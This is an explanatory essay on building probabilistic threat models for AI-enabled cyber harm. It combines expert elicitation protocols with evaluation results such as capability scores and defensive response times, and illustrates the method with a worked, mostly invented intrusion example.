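# Combining expert judgement and evaluation results in probabilistic threat models

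## What a probabilistic threat model is and why it needs two kinds of input

A probabilistic threat model splits a path to harm into steps and gives each step a probability or a quantity, so that an analyst can calculate the overall risk. The harm is usually intentional. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling in which an adversary, such as a criminal group, sets out to do the damage.

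When the harm involves an advanced AI system, the numbers in the model come from both structured expert judgement and measurement. In structured expert judgement, analysts collect estimates from experts under a fixed protocol, with stated uncertainty and a rule for pooling them. The measurements include capability scores and defensive response times. A capability score is an AI system's result on a test, such as the share of tasks it solved, and a defensive response time is how long defenders take to detect, contain or repair. Expert opinions and test results take different forms, so much of the work is converting both into something that a single calculation can use.

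The running example is an AI-assisted intrusion into a firm. Its only real input is an evaluation result of 6 successes in 10 runs. All the other numbers are invented.

### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

Most of this work takes its definition of risk from two American risk analysts. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers form a list of triplets,

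$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\},$$

where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage it does. One line of the list for the firm might read: an intruder steals customer records; 2 percent a year; 5 million dollars (all invented). The risk is the whole list.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence", which can give the same result for very different risks. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion and an even chance of losing $2 million both have an expected loss of $1 million, yet a firm that could absorb the smaller loss might not survive the larger. They preferred to sort the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting with the worst. This produces a curve that gives the probability of reaching or exceeding any level of damage.

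They also separated risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, and risk includes the likelihood that the source causes damage. The ocean is the same hazard to someone in a rowboat and someone on a liner, but the person in the rowboat faces a much greater risk. In a threat model, the AI system's capability is part of the hazard, which is important when developers set safety limits in terms of capability.

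### Nodes, distributions and networks

The triplets don't specify where each probability comes from. Hardly anyone can estimate the probability of a whole attack directly, so the analyst breaks it into uncertain quantities, called nodes, such as whether the attacker gains access to the firm's network. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given another, such as the chance that the attacker does damage, given access. A probability distribution describes how likely each possible value of a quantity is. Instead of just "15 percent", an expert might say that 15 percent is the most likely value for the probability of access and that she is 90 percent confident it lies between 5 and 35 percent (invented figures). Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, collect every estimate as a most likely value with an interval around it.

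Two more terms describe what the AI system adds. The baseline is the risk without the AI system under assessment, and uplift is the change from the baseline when attackers have it. For a single attempted intrusion, with invented figures throughout:

| | Baseline | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains access | 10% | 15% |
| Attacker does damage, given access | 20% | 30% |
| Attacker gains access and does damage | 2% | 4.5% |

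The last row is the product of the two above it. The AI system makes each step 1.5 times as likely and the whole attack 2.25 times as likely, because the uplift multiplies across steps.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of nodes and arrows in which each node's probabilities depend on the nodes that point to it. In the example, one node would represent whether the attacker has the AI system. Arrows would run from that node to access and to damage, and from access to damage. If 40 percent of attackers have the system (another invented figure), the chance that an attempt ends in damage is 0.4 × 4.5% + 0.6 × 2% = 3%. An analyst can also reason against the direction of the arrows. If she learns that an attempt ended in damage, she would raise the probability that the attacker had the AI system from 40 to 60 percent, since attackers who had it account for 1.8 of the 3 percentage points.

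Much of the appeal of a Bayesian network is that evidence about one node can be used to revise all the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends Bayesian networks for AI risk partly for that reason and sketches one for phishing.

The choice of baseline deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Murray and colleagues start from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that many developers instead compare a new model with the AI systems already available. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that each of five successive systems raises the risk by 20 percent over the one before. No single comparison would look alarming, but the risk would end up at about two and a half times its original level.

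### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability can express two different things, which Kaplan and Garrick illustrated with two questions about a coin. They asked for the probability of heads on the next toss and the share of heads in 10,000 tosses. For a fair coin, the probability is one half and the share will almost certainly be between 48 and 52 percent. For a bent coin whose bias is unknown, if we treat every bias as equally likely, the probability of heads on the next toss is still one half, but the share of heads could be almost anything.

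Ignorance of the bias is epistemic uncertainty: it comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence, here more tosses, could reduce it. The scatter of individual tosses is aleatory uncertainty, the variation that would remain even if someone told us the bias exactly. Kaplan and Garrick used other words for the same division. They kept "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge, and so spoke of the probability of a frequency. If $\phi$ is the coin's long-run frequency of heads and $p(\phi)$ describes what we believe about it, then

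$$P(\text{heads on the next toss}) = \int_0^1 \phi \, p(\phi)\, d\phi .$$

The integral gives one half for both coins, so that number alone can't distinguish them. The difference between them is large for rare, bad outcomes. The chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 with the fair coin and 1 in 11 with the bent one.

Intrusions work the same way. The rate at which attackers succeed against firms of a certain type corresponds to the coin's bias, and the outcome of one attack to a toss. If the rate is higher than the analyst's best estimate, it is higher for all those firms at once, so uncertainty about the rate makes a year with many successful attacks much more likely than the best estimate alone would suggest. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick replaced the single probability in each triplet with a distribution over frequencies, which turns the risk curve into a family of curves. An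 analyst can then say she is 90 percent confident that damage above some level happens no more often than a stated rate.

Touzet and colleagues judge the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic, meaning that more evidence could in principle reduce it. There is little history to learn from, and outside researchers often lack access to the models. Developers also build these systems by optimisation over data, without a blueprint of the internal logic, so they cannot predict behaviour from the design as an aircraft engineer can. Touzet and colleagues therefore expect much of this uncertainty to last as long as developers build AI in the present way.

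### Why neither input is enough alone

A capability score is the most solid number in the model, but its scope is narrow. Six successes in ten runs is evidence of how often the system completes one task in one test environment, but not of how many attackers will try, which firms they will choose, how quickly those firms will respond or how much a successful attack will cost. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model and say that analysts go wrong when they treat them as its output.

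The score is an imperfect measure even of capability. Murray and colleagues observe that performance on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, may reflect several capabilities at once. Jackson and colleagues warn that tests often understate what determined attackers could do by combining a model's output with existing tools. A test environment with no defenders would tend to overstate what attackers could do.

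Experts can judge much of what the score leaves out. Someone who has investigated intrusions for years has a view on what attackers want and where they usually fail. But an equally experienced investigator may have a different view, and an analyst has no simple way to tell which is nearer the truth. Kaplan and Garrick, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, held that two rational people with identical background knowledge must assign identical probabilities. That may be right as an ideal, but it does little to settle disagreements in practice, because no two experts have identical background knowledge.

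Experts on AI-enabled harm can seldom check their estimates against outcomes, as a weather forecaster can the next day, because, as Murray and colleagues concede, there is very little data on realised harm that anyone can link directly to AI systems. They note one exception, biological weapons, where the absence of recent attacks puts an upper bound on the estimates. They also found few people who know both AI and a given risk domain, so they have experimented with using language models as estimators.

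A probabilistic threat model therefore combines measurements of what the system and the defenders can do with expert judgement about the rest. Judgement also enters at the steps that appear to rest on measurement. Murray and colleagues, for example, use capability scores as key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that serve as indirect evidence about a node, but in their method experts also decide what a given score implies for the node.

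### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear analysts began using this approach in the 1970s, before it was applied to AI. Severe reactor accidents are too rare to estimate their probability by counting them, so analysts calculated it from the failure rates of individual components. The best-known early example is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Many component failure rates were uncertain, and analysts used expert estimates where records were lacking. Murray and colleagues cite the nuclear industry as a precedent for using experts.

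Kaplan and Garrick worked on nuclear risk, and one of their examples combines different kinds of input on a small scale. They wanted to estimate the frequency of turbine trips, a type of shutdown, at one plant. They used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to combine general engineering knowledge of the turbine, the records of similar plants and the plant's own short record. When people complained that there was too little data to use probability, they answered that probability is "the science of handling the lack of data".

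Criticisms of the early nuclear studies apply at least as strongly to AI threat models. An official review of the Reactor Safety Study objected mainly to how it handled the uncertainty in its risk curves. Other critics said that a finite list of scenarios always leaves something out. Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts should add an "other" category and estimate its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened in all the years of operation so far. This is a reasonable answer for a reactor with a settled design, but a much weaker one for AI systems that developers replace every few months, because the absence of such events with one model is poor evidence about the next.

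### Capability thresholds and risk estimates

These models are of practical interest because AI developers mostly set their safety limits by other means. Leading companies publish safety frameworks that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards, and nearly all of them use a capability threshold. In the 2025 versions that Jackson and colleagues compared, OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk covered a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Anthropic's framework referred to the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks. Meta started from outcomes and threat scenarios instead. A few companies attached numbers, such as Magic, a smaller developer, which specified a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs.

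A risk threshold limits how often harm may occur, whatever the cause. For example, US aviation regulators require that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Jackson and colleagues found that developers' cyber thresholds generally lack explicit probabilities. A model either crosses the threshold or doesn't, and the threshold often depends on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "material". Murray and colleagues add that such wording is hard to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the baseline damage and yearly losses don't change, someone can go back and find the mistake, but a prediction that risk will rise "significantly" is too vague to check this way.

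Capability thresholds still have an advantage, because a developer can test a capability before release, while an estimate of harm depends on assumptions about attackers and defenders whom the developer does not control. European policy reflects both considerations. Providers can voluntarily use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the code's safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

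Signatories commit to running model evaluations and to gathering general information about each systemic risk. Expert panels are one suggested way to gather that information. Signatories then carry out "systemic risk modelling" (Measure 3.3), which the glossary defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. The drafters avoided the term "threat modelling" only because it has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity. Under Measure 3.4, signatories "estimate the probability and severity of harm".

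Measure 3.4 explicitly asks for risk estimates, but they don't have to be numerical. A probability distribution would satisfy it, and so might a label such as "moderate". When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, Measure 4.1 requires them to define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities and lets them add risk estimates. The requirement to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of modelling and estimation is stricter, and the standard will rise if quantitative methods improve.

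## Breaking the threat into steps and assigning evidence to each

An estimate of risk depends heavily on how the analyst divides up the path to harm. Murray and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk management, use a procedure with six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model. Each scenario fixes an actor, a target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Then split the chance of success into the steps of the attack.
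3. Estimate the baseline value of every factor and step from historical rates, past cases and incident reports.
4. Choose key risk indicators, mostly benchmark scores, that bear on those values.
5. Ask experts what each value would be if the attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation into a distribution for the overall risk.

The researchers have applied the method in depth only to cyber attacks. They expect it to suit other risks, such as biological weapons, that involve an actor, a sequence of events and a measurable harm, but they don't claim that it suits diffuse effects like job losses.

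### Fixing the scenario

The procedure starts by specifying who attacks whom, and how, because nobody can say how likely "a cyber attack" in general is to succeed. An investigator may well have a view, however, on how often organised criminals get into the networks of mid-sized hospitals.

Murray and colleagues take the options from existing classifications where they can. For actors, they use a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute, which runs from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For targets, they use government lists of critical infrastructure sectors. Combining these with the types of attack gives 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favour those with precedents. They also check that the remaining scenarios cover the different ways AI could help attackers, by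 improving attacks, increasing their number or making new ones possible.

They concede that this selection leans towards attacks that have happened before, but defend it by noting that their models look only twelve months ahead. With this selection, the model may leave out a new kind of actor using a new method on a new target. An analyst also cannot treat the sum of the chosen scenarios as the total risk.

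The expected loss in a scenario is the product of the four factors. As an invented example, suppose that five criminal groups each attack a firm four times a year, that 4.5 percent of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the firm 5 million dollars. The expected loss is 5 × 4 × 0.045 × 5 million, or 4.5 million dollars a year. Murray and colleagues keep the number of groups separate from the attempts per group because AI could change them for different reasons. It might draw in people who would not otherwise have tried, and it might let existing groups work faster.

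### How finely to split an attack

Touzet and colleagues describe two standard ways of laying out a sequence of events. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it, while an event tree starts from an initial event and works forward through the possible outcomes. Murray and colleagues break down the probability of a successful attack roughly as a fault tree would. They start from a successful attack, ask what had to happen for it to succeed, and repeat the question for each answer.

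Small steps are easier to estimate because the expert doesn't have to weigh several things at once. Estimating them separately also shows which one holds attackers back, and therefore where a defence or a further test would be most useful. Small steps also fit the evidence better, since most benchmarks measure something narrow.

An expert who judges a whole stage can draw on a general sense of how often it succeeds, including by means she couldn't list. Once the analyst breaks the stage into particular routes, the estimate leaves out any route that isn't listed. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same small step, and then the combined figures may not describe any possible attack. Every extra step also takes more of the experts' time. Murray and colleagues report that a single model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of skills.

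They stop splitting the threat into steps once an expert could estimate each step and the steps cover the different ways AI could help. They leave out any step that an attacker could skip, and any step that would fail only for reasons an earlier step already covers. They avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path. If there is data on how often a stage succeeds but none on how it succeeds, they keep that stage as a single step.

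If an analyst gives a skippable step an 80 percent chance and multiplies it in as though it were necessary, the risk estimate will be a fifth too low. The main rule for when to stop splitting stages is rather loose, because experts can nearly always produce a number when asked. A stricter rule would be to split a stage only when its parts have different evidence behind them.

Some steps don't need an uplift estimate either. In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues skip it when a step's baseline probability of success is above 85 percent, because even raising it to 100 percent would increase the risk by less than a fifth.

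### Combining the steps

When an attacker must complete every one of $k$ steps, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. This is an AND combination:

$$P_{\text{all}} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i .$$

Each $p_i$ has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. An expert can easily get this wrong by picturing a typical attacker at every step, and will then underestimate the risk. In an invented example, half of all attackers are skilled, with a 25 percent chance of access and a 50 percent chance of doing damage once inside. The other half are unskilled, with chances of 5 and 10 percent. The average attacker has a 15 percent chance of access and a 30 percent chance of doing damage, which multiply to 4.5 percent. The true figure is 6.5 percent, because five in six of the attackers who get in are skilled, which makes the chance of damage given access 43 percent.

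When any one of several routes is enough, the analyst works out the chance that they all fail and subtracts it from one. This is an OR combination:

$$P_{\text{any}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - p_j).$$

If two independent routes have a 20 and a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28 percent. If the routes tend to succeed or fail together, perhaps because both depend on how alert the staff are, the chance is lower, though never below 20 percent.

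Murray and colleagues add a third rule, CHOICE, for cases where taking one route rules out the others. For example, an attacker might have two ways to remove data but be unable to try the second without exposing the first. The overall chance of success is then the average of the routes' chances, weighted by how often attackers choose each route. If attackers choose the 20 and 10 percent routes equally often, the overall chance is 15 percent, about half the OR result.

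Both OR and CHOICE cover only the routes on the analyst's list. A "leak" term can account for unlisted routes. For example, an unlisted route with a 2 percent chance would raise the OR result from 28 to just over 29 percent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero for simplicity, which biases their estimates downwards.

Some nodes follow none of these rules. For example, an analyst might think that convincing messages matter a lot when email filters are weak but hardly at all when the filters are strong. Such a node needs a conditional probability table, which has one row for every combination of the parents' states and gives the node's probabilities in each. The number of rows is the number of states of each parent multiplied together, so three parents with four states each need 64 rows, and a fourth such parent would bring the total to 256.

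Experts would struggle to fill in a table of that size. Murray and colleagues ask for four numbers per estimate (a best guess, a low value, a high value and a degree of confidence), so even a yes-or-no node with 64 rows would require 256 answers from each expert. An OR combination needs only one probability per route, so ten routes require ten numbers instead of a full table of 1,024 rows. This simplification depends on the routes working independently, which an analyst should check before relying on it.

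### Assigning evidence: the phishing case

Jackson and colleagues worked through how to assign evidence for phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain information or access. They drew four qualitative findings from published studies and industry reports: AI makes content more realistic, improves targeting and personalisation, automates infrastructure, and increases volume and scope. They then listed measurements, for both attackers and defenders, that could inform each finding. Some come from red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a system's safeguards.

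| Finding | Measures of attack | Measures of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic content | Benchmark scores; red-team tests of refusals and content filters | Red-team tests of filters and of tools that detect synthetic content |
| Targeting and personalisation | Benchmark scores; threat intelligence | Loss of detection accuracy on personalised messages; effect of retraining staff |
| Automated infrastructure | Tests of planning, tool use and autonomous work; price and availability of criminal AI services | Time to contain an attack; speed of automated responses |
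| Volume and scope | Past counts of attacks; studies of how many more people reach a given skill level | Refusal rates; cost of defences and the chance that firms apply them properly |

These measures vary widely in how easily they convert into probabilities. A refusal rate is already a proportion. An analyst can convert a time to contain into a probability only by comparing it with the time an attack takes, and there is no obvious way to convert the price of a criminal service. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method yet for turning evaluation results into probabilities.

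Some of their figures could also easily be assigned to the wrong node. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. These counts are good evidence of volume but weak evidence of uplift, because volume could have risen for many reasons besides AI. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may overstate a threat to sell protection against it.

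A click rate is closer to what the model needs. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which a largely automated system researched its targets and wrote to them. It drew clicks from 54 percent of them, about the same as human experts achieved and far more than the 12 percent for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model used as a detector caught 97.25 percent of phishing messages with no false alarms. If a firm ran that detector on all its mail, 2.75 percent of phishing messages would get through, and about 1.5 percent (54 percent of 2.75) would lead to a click. This last figure is correct only if the messages that escape the detector are no more persuasive than the rest. The gap between 54 and 1.5 percent still shows that the model needs a node for whether the firm uses such a detector.

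Jackson and colleagues sketch a Bayesian network for phishing in which attack nodes such as "AI Linguistic Mastery" and defence nodes such as "Technical Email Filtering" lead to a final node for whether an employee opens a malicious email. They did not fit the network to data, so it can't be used to estimate risk. They concluded from experiments with small trial networks that enough published information exists, but extracting and combining it would take a lot of work.

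### Attackers who respond to defences

The weights in a CHOICE combination represent attackers' decisions, which can change in response to defences. Unlike a flood, a burglar who finds the front door locked may try the back. Any fixed probability for what an attacker will do is therefore doubtful.

The US National Research Council raised the problem in its 2008 review of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment. The assessment used an event tree in which experts assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices. The reviewers wanted the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe defences and pursue their own goals. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues challenged that conclusion in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that every probability is conditional on what the assessor knows at the time, whether it concerns a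 terrorist attack, an earthquake or a mechanical failure. They also pointed out that intelligence agencies have relevant knowledge because they continually watch terrorists' activities, motives and capabilities.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011), a reply to Ezell and colleagues, describes a hypothetical case in which experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem too hard, so he carries out the third. The ranking is then wrong because it was published, even if the experts were competent.

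The problem does not depend on a leak. In another of their examples, plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B 60 percent, and either would kill a million people. The defender can concentrate on one target, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts them to 200,000 at both. Since plan B looks better to the attacker, a conventional analysis would put everything into defending against it. But the attacker may investigate before he chooses, and the probability of each attack depends on what he is able to find out. The expected deaths below follow from Brown and Cox's figures:

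| What the attacker can find out first | Chance he tries A | Chance he tries B | Expected deaths, all defence on B | Expected deaths, defence split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies has no single correct probability of attack. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad, which here means splitting the budget.

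Historical data can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox invent a record of attacks by elite and ordinary attackers. Within each group, type B attacks succeeded about twice as often as type A. Overall, though, 46 percent of type A attacks succeeded and only 11 percent of type B, because elite attackers carried out nearly all the type A attacks and ordinary ones nearly all the type B attacks. A defender who looked only at the overall rates would block type A. If the elite attackers then switched to type B, their success rate would rise from 50 to 91 percent. Specifying the type of actor at the start, as Murray and colleagues do, would prevent this particular mistake, provided that the defender's records distinguish the types of actor.

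In a further reply, Brown and Cox say that having intelligence analysts allow for what the attacker knows may be worse than useless when the attacker knows things the analysts don't.

Ezell and colleagues are right that a probability can express ignorance about someone's choice, and Brown and Cox accept that the logic seems sound for a single decision-maker. The problem arises when the analyst changes the defences but keeps the same probability. The objection therefore applies less to an estimate of AI uplift at one firm with constant defences than to a comparison of possible defences. A criminal group with thousands of potential victims is also unlikely to have read any one firm's risk model, although it will notice which firms are hard to get into.

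An analyst can instead model the attackers' choice explicitly, using a decision tree or game tree that sets out what attackers want, what they can learn and what they would then do. In the CHOICE example, the two routes give attackers a 20 percent and a 10 percent chance of access. If the firm cuts the 20 percent route to 2 percent (an invented figure) and the weights stay at half and half, the overall chance of access falls from 15 to 6 percent. If all the attackers move to the other route, it falls only to 10 percent. The explicit model estimates the benefit more realistically, but its assumptions about attackers' goals and information are also expert judgements. A simple compromise is to report two results, one with the weights fixed and one with every attacker on the best remaining route.

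### Setting up the running example

The running example follows 20 intrusion campaigns a year against one firm. Criminal groups run the campaigns to steal customer records, and all of them have access to the AI system under assessment. The model estimates the chance that at least one campaign succeeds in a year, but not the damage that would follow.

The two-step version of this attack had a single node for doing damage once inside. This version splits that node in two because each part relies on different evidence. A test of the AI system helps estimate whether attackers could finish the technical work, and the firm's response times help estimate whether they would finish soon enough. Access remains a single node because experts can judge how often attackers of this kind get in, and splitting that judgement by route would omit any routes nobody listed.

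| Node | Meaning | Evidence | First value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The campaign gets into the firm's network | Structured expert judgement | 15% (invented) |
| Technical completion | Given access, the attackers could finish the work if nobody interrupted them | 6 successes in 10 test runs, plus judgement about how the test differs from the firm | 60% (the raw test result) |
| Finishing before containment | Given access and the ability to finish, they do so before defenders stop them | Defensive response times | 50% (invented) |

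The words "if nobody interrupted them" keep the last two nodes separate. Without those words, an expert might lower the chance of technical completion to allow for alert defenders, and the model would count the defenders' effect twice.

A campaign succeeds only if all three things happen, so its chance of success is 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 4.5 percent. If the campaigns are independent, the annual result is an OR combination of 20 equal chances:

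$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - 0.045)^{20} \approx 60\%.$$

With the invented baseline of 2 percent per campaign, the same formula gives an annual chance of 33 percent. The AI system multiplies the chance of success in one campaign by 2.25 but the annual chance of at least one success by only about 1.8, because a year with several successes counts the same as a year with one. These are single values with no uncertainty attached, and the 60 percent for technical completion relies on the test matching the firm's network perfectly, which it surely doesn't.

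Campaigns are also unlikely to be independent of each other. Touzet and colleagues describe attackers who fail in their first hundred attempts and use what they learned in the next one. Treating such attempts as independent and identical underestimates the chance of an eventual breach. Defenders also learn from failed attacks, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

The number of campaigns may not stay at 20 either. Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance of success should attract more attackers, and that their models omit this effect. If the AI system drew in another ten campaigns a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success would rise from 60 to 75 percent even if none of the three nodes changed.

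## Turning expert judgement into probabilities

In the running example, no test measures how often attackers would get into the firm's network. The model has so far used a made-up figure of 15 percent. A real analyst would ask several people who investigate intrusions, and would need to record how unsure each person is and how much they disagree.

### Words and bands

Many experts would rather answer in words, which hides disagreement. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, he and his colleagues wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what probability they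 had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Publishing definitions of probability words helps only a little. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" as at least 90 percent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked volunteers what probabilities sentences from IPCC reports expressed. Even volunteers who could see the definitions gave answers closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Volunteers did better when the sentence itself included the numerical range. Definitions also differ between institutions. US intelligence agencies use "likely" for 55 to 80 percent, so an intelligence analyst would call a 60 percent chance "likely", while a climate scientist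 would call it "about as likely as not".

"Significant" is worse, because it doesn't indicate a scale. In the invented figures for a single intrusion, the AI system raised the chance of access from 10 to 15 percent. One expert might call that increase significant because the chance rose by half, and another might call it minor because it rose by five percentage points, although they agree on both numbers. Among the developers' thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected, Microsoft's uses "meaningful uplift" for both its High and Critical levels, which differ only in the type of attacker and attack. Magic's policy also uses a vague term, referring to an attacker with "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

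Fixed probability bands are a compromise between words and exact numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) uses bands that each span orders of magnitude. Murray and colleagues describe the method as combining a likelihood band with a severity level in a ten-level risk matrix. The likelihood is the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. An expert only has to decide whether the probability of an event is closer to one in a hundred or one in a thousand, which is often the most precise estimate anyone can defend. Bands are also a quick way to sort a long list of scenarios.

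Bands this wide are of little use for measuring uplift. A band from 10 to 100 percent would contain both the 10 percent baseline and the 15 percent with AI, so the model would show no uplift. The uncertainty also grows quickly when an analyst multiplies bands. Three steps that each fall between 10 and 100 percent give an overall chance anywhere between 0.1 and 100 percent. Analysts can sensibly use bands to choose the scenarios, then ask experts for numbers in the few that matter.

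### Getting experts to answer the same question

Probability estimates don't help much if the experts have different events in mind. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI, commenting on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, reported that experts often interpret even questions about very narrow steps differently. A question about access therefore has to specify the AI system, the period and what counts as access, as well as the scenario.

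The question also has to specify that it asks for an average. An expert might believe that attackers nearly always get into careless firms and almost never into careful ones. If asked only how likely access is, she might answer "anywhere from 0 to 100 percent", even though she is fairly sure that the average is about 20 percent. Murray and colleagues ask explicitly for the average success rate across attempts, so that the expert's range reflects epistemic uncertainty about that average rather than differences between firms. A suitable question for the running example would be "Of every 100 campaigns like this one against firms like this one in the next year, how many would get into the network?"

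### Four protocols

A protocol sets how experts receive information, when they see each other's answers and how the analyst combines those answers. Researchers at RAND developed Delphi, the oldest of the common protocols, in the 1950s. The experts first read the same briefing and separately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments, and the experts revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers change little.

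Delphi can include very large or scattered groups because nobody has to meet. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. Anonymity also stops the most senior person from dominating. But experts who never speak to each other may not discover that they interpreted a question differently, and some may move towards the group's average only because it is the average.

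Delphi is also slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round study takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. At the extreme, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study of five power plants involved several hundred experts over several years.

IDEA is a modified Delphi that adds a conversation. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) set out the procedure in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol*, and Murray and colleagues use it as follows:

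1. Investigate: each expert studies the risk model and the background evidence, then gives private estimates with written reasons.
2. Discuss: the facilitator shows the group its first answers, and the experts talk through the largest disagreements.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second set of estimates, which may be the same as the first.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second set mathematically.

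Experts using IDEA don't have to reach a consensus, so their final answers can still show disagreement. The method suits a small panel that has to estimate many quantities remotely. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used it with nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, ran the discussion. One ransomware model had ten quantities to estimate at each of five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range, and then revise them.

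SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, instead aims for a single distribution that the group accepts. O'Hagan (2019) explains it in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. The experts review a dossier of evidence and privately give a plausible range, a median (the value that the true one is equally likely to be above or below) and usually the quartiles (which split each half into two equally likely parts). The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group. After discussing the differences, the experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them all. The facilitator fits a distribution to that view and shows the experts what it implies so that they can correct it.

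Having experts agree on a single distribution through discussion takes a skilled facilitator and a lot of time for each quantity, so it makes most sense for the one or two nodes that affect the result most. The main danger is that a forceful expert sways the group. An analyst should keep the curves each expert drew privately, because the agreed distribution won't show how far apart the experts were at the start.

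Roger Cooke, a mathematician, doubted that analysts should give every expert an equal say. In his classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), experts also answer "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each one, they usually give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, and over many questions the true answers should fall into them in the proportions 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. If $p_i$ are those proportions and $s_i$ the proportions that actually occurred over $N$ questions, the expert's accuracy score is

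$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. The analyst multiplies it by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, usually gives no weight to anyone below a minimum accuracy, and scales the results so that the weights add up to one.

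A few more misses can greatly lower an expert's accuracy score. Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions (invented results). The true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 times into the first expert's four intervals, so she misses with two of her 90 percent ranges, and her score is 0.83. They fall 3, 2, 3 and 2 times into the second expert's intervals, so he misses with five, and his score is 0.014. Her score is about 60 times as high as his, so she would get about 97 percent of the weight even if he got twice as much credit for narrow ranges.

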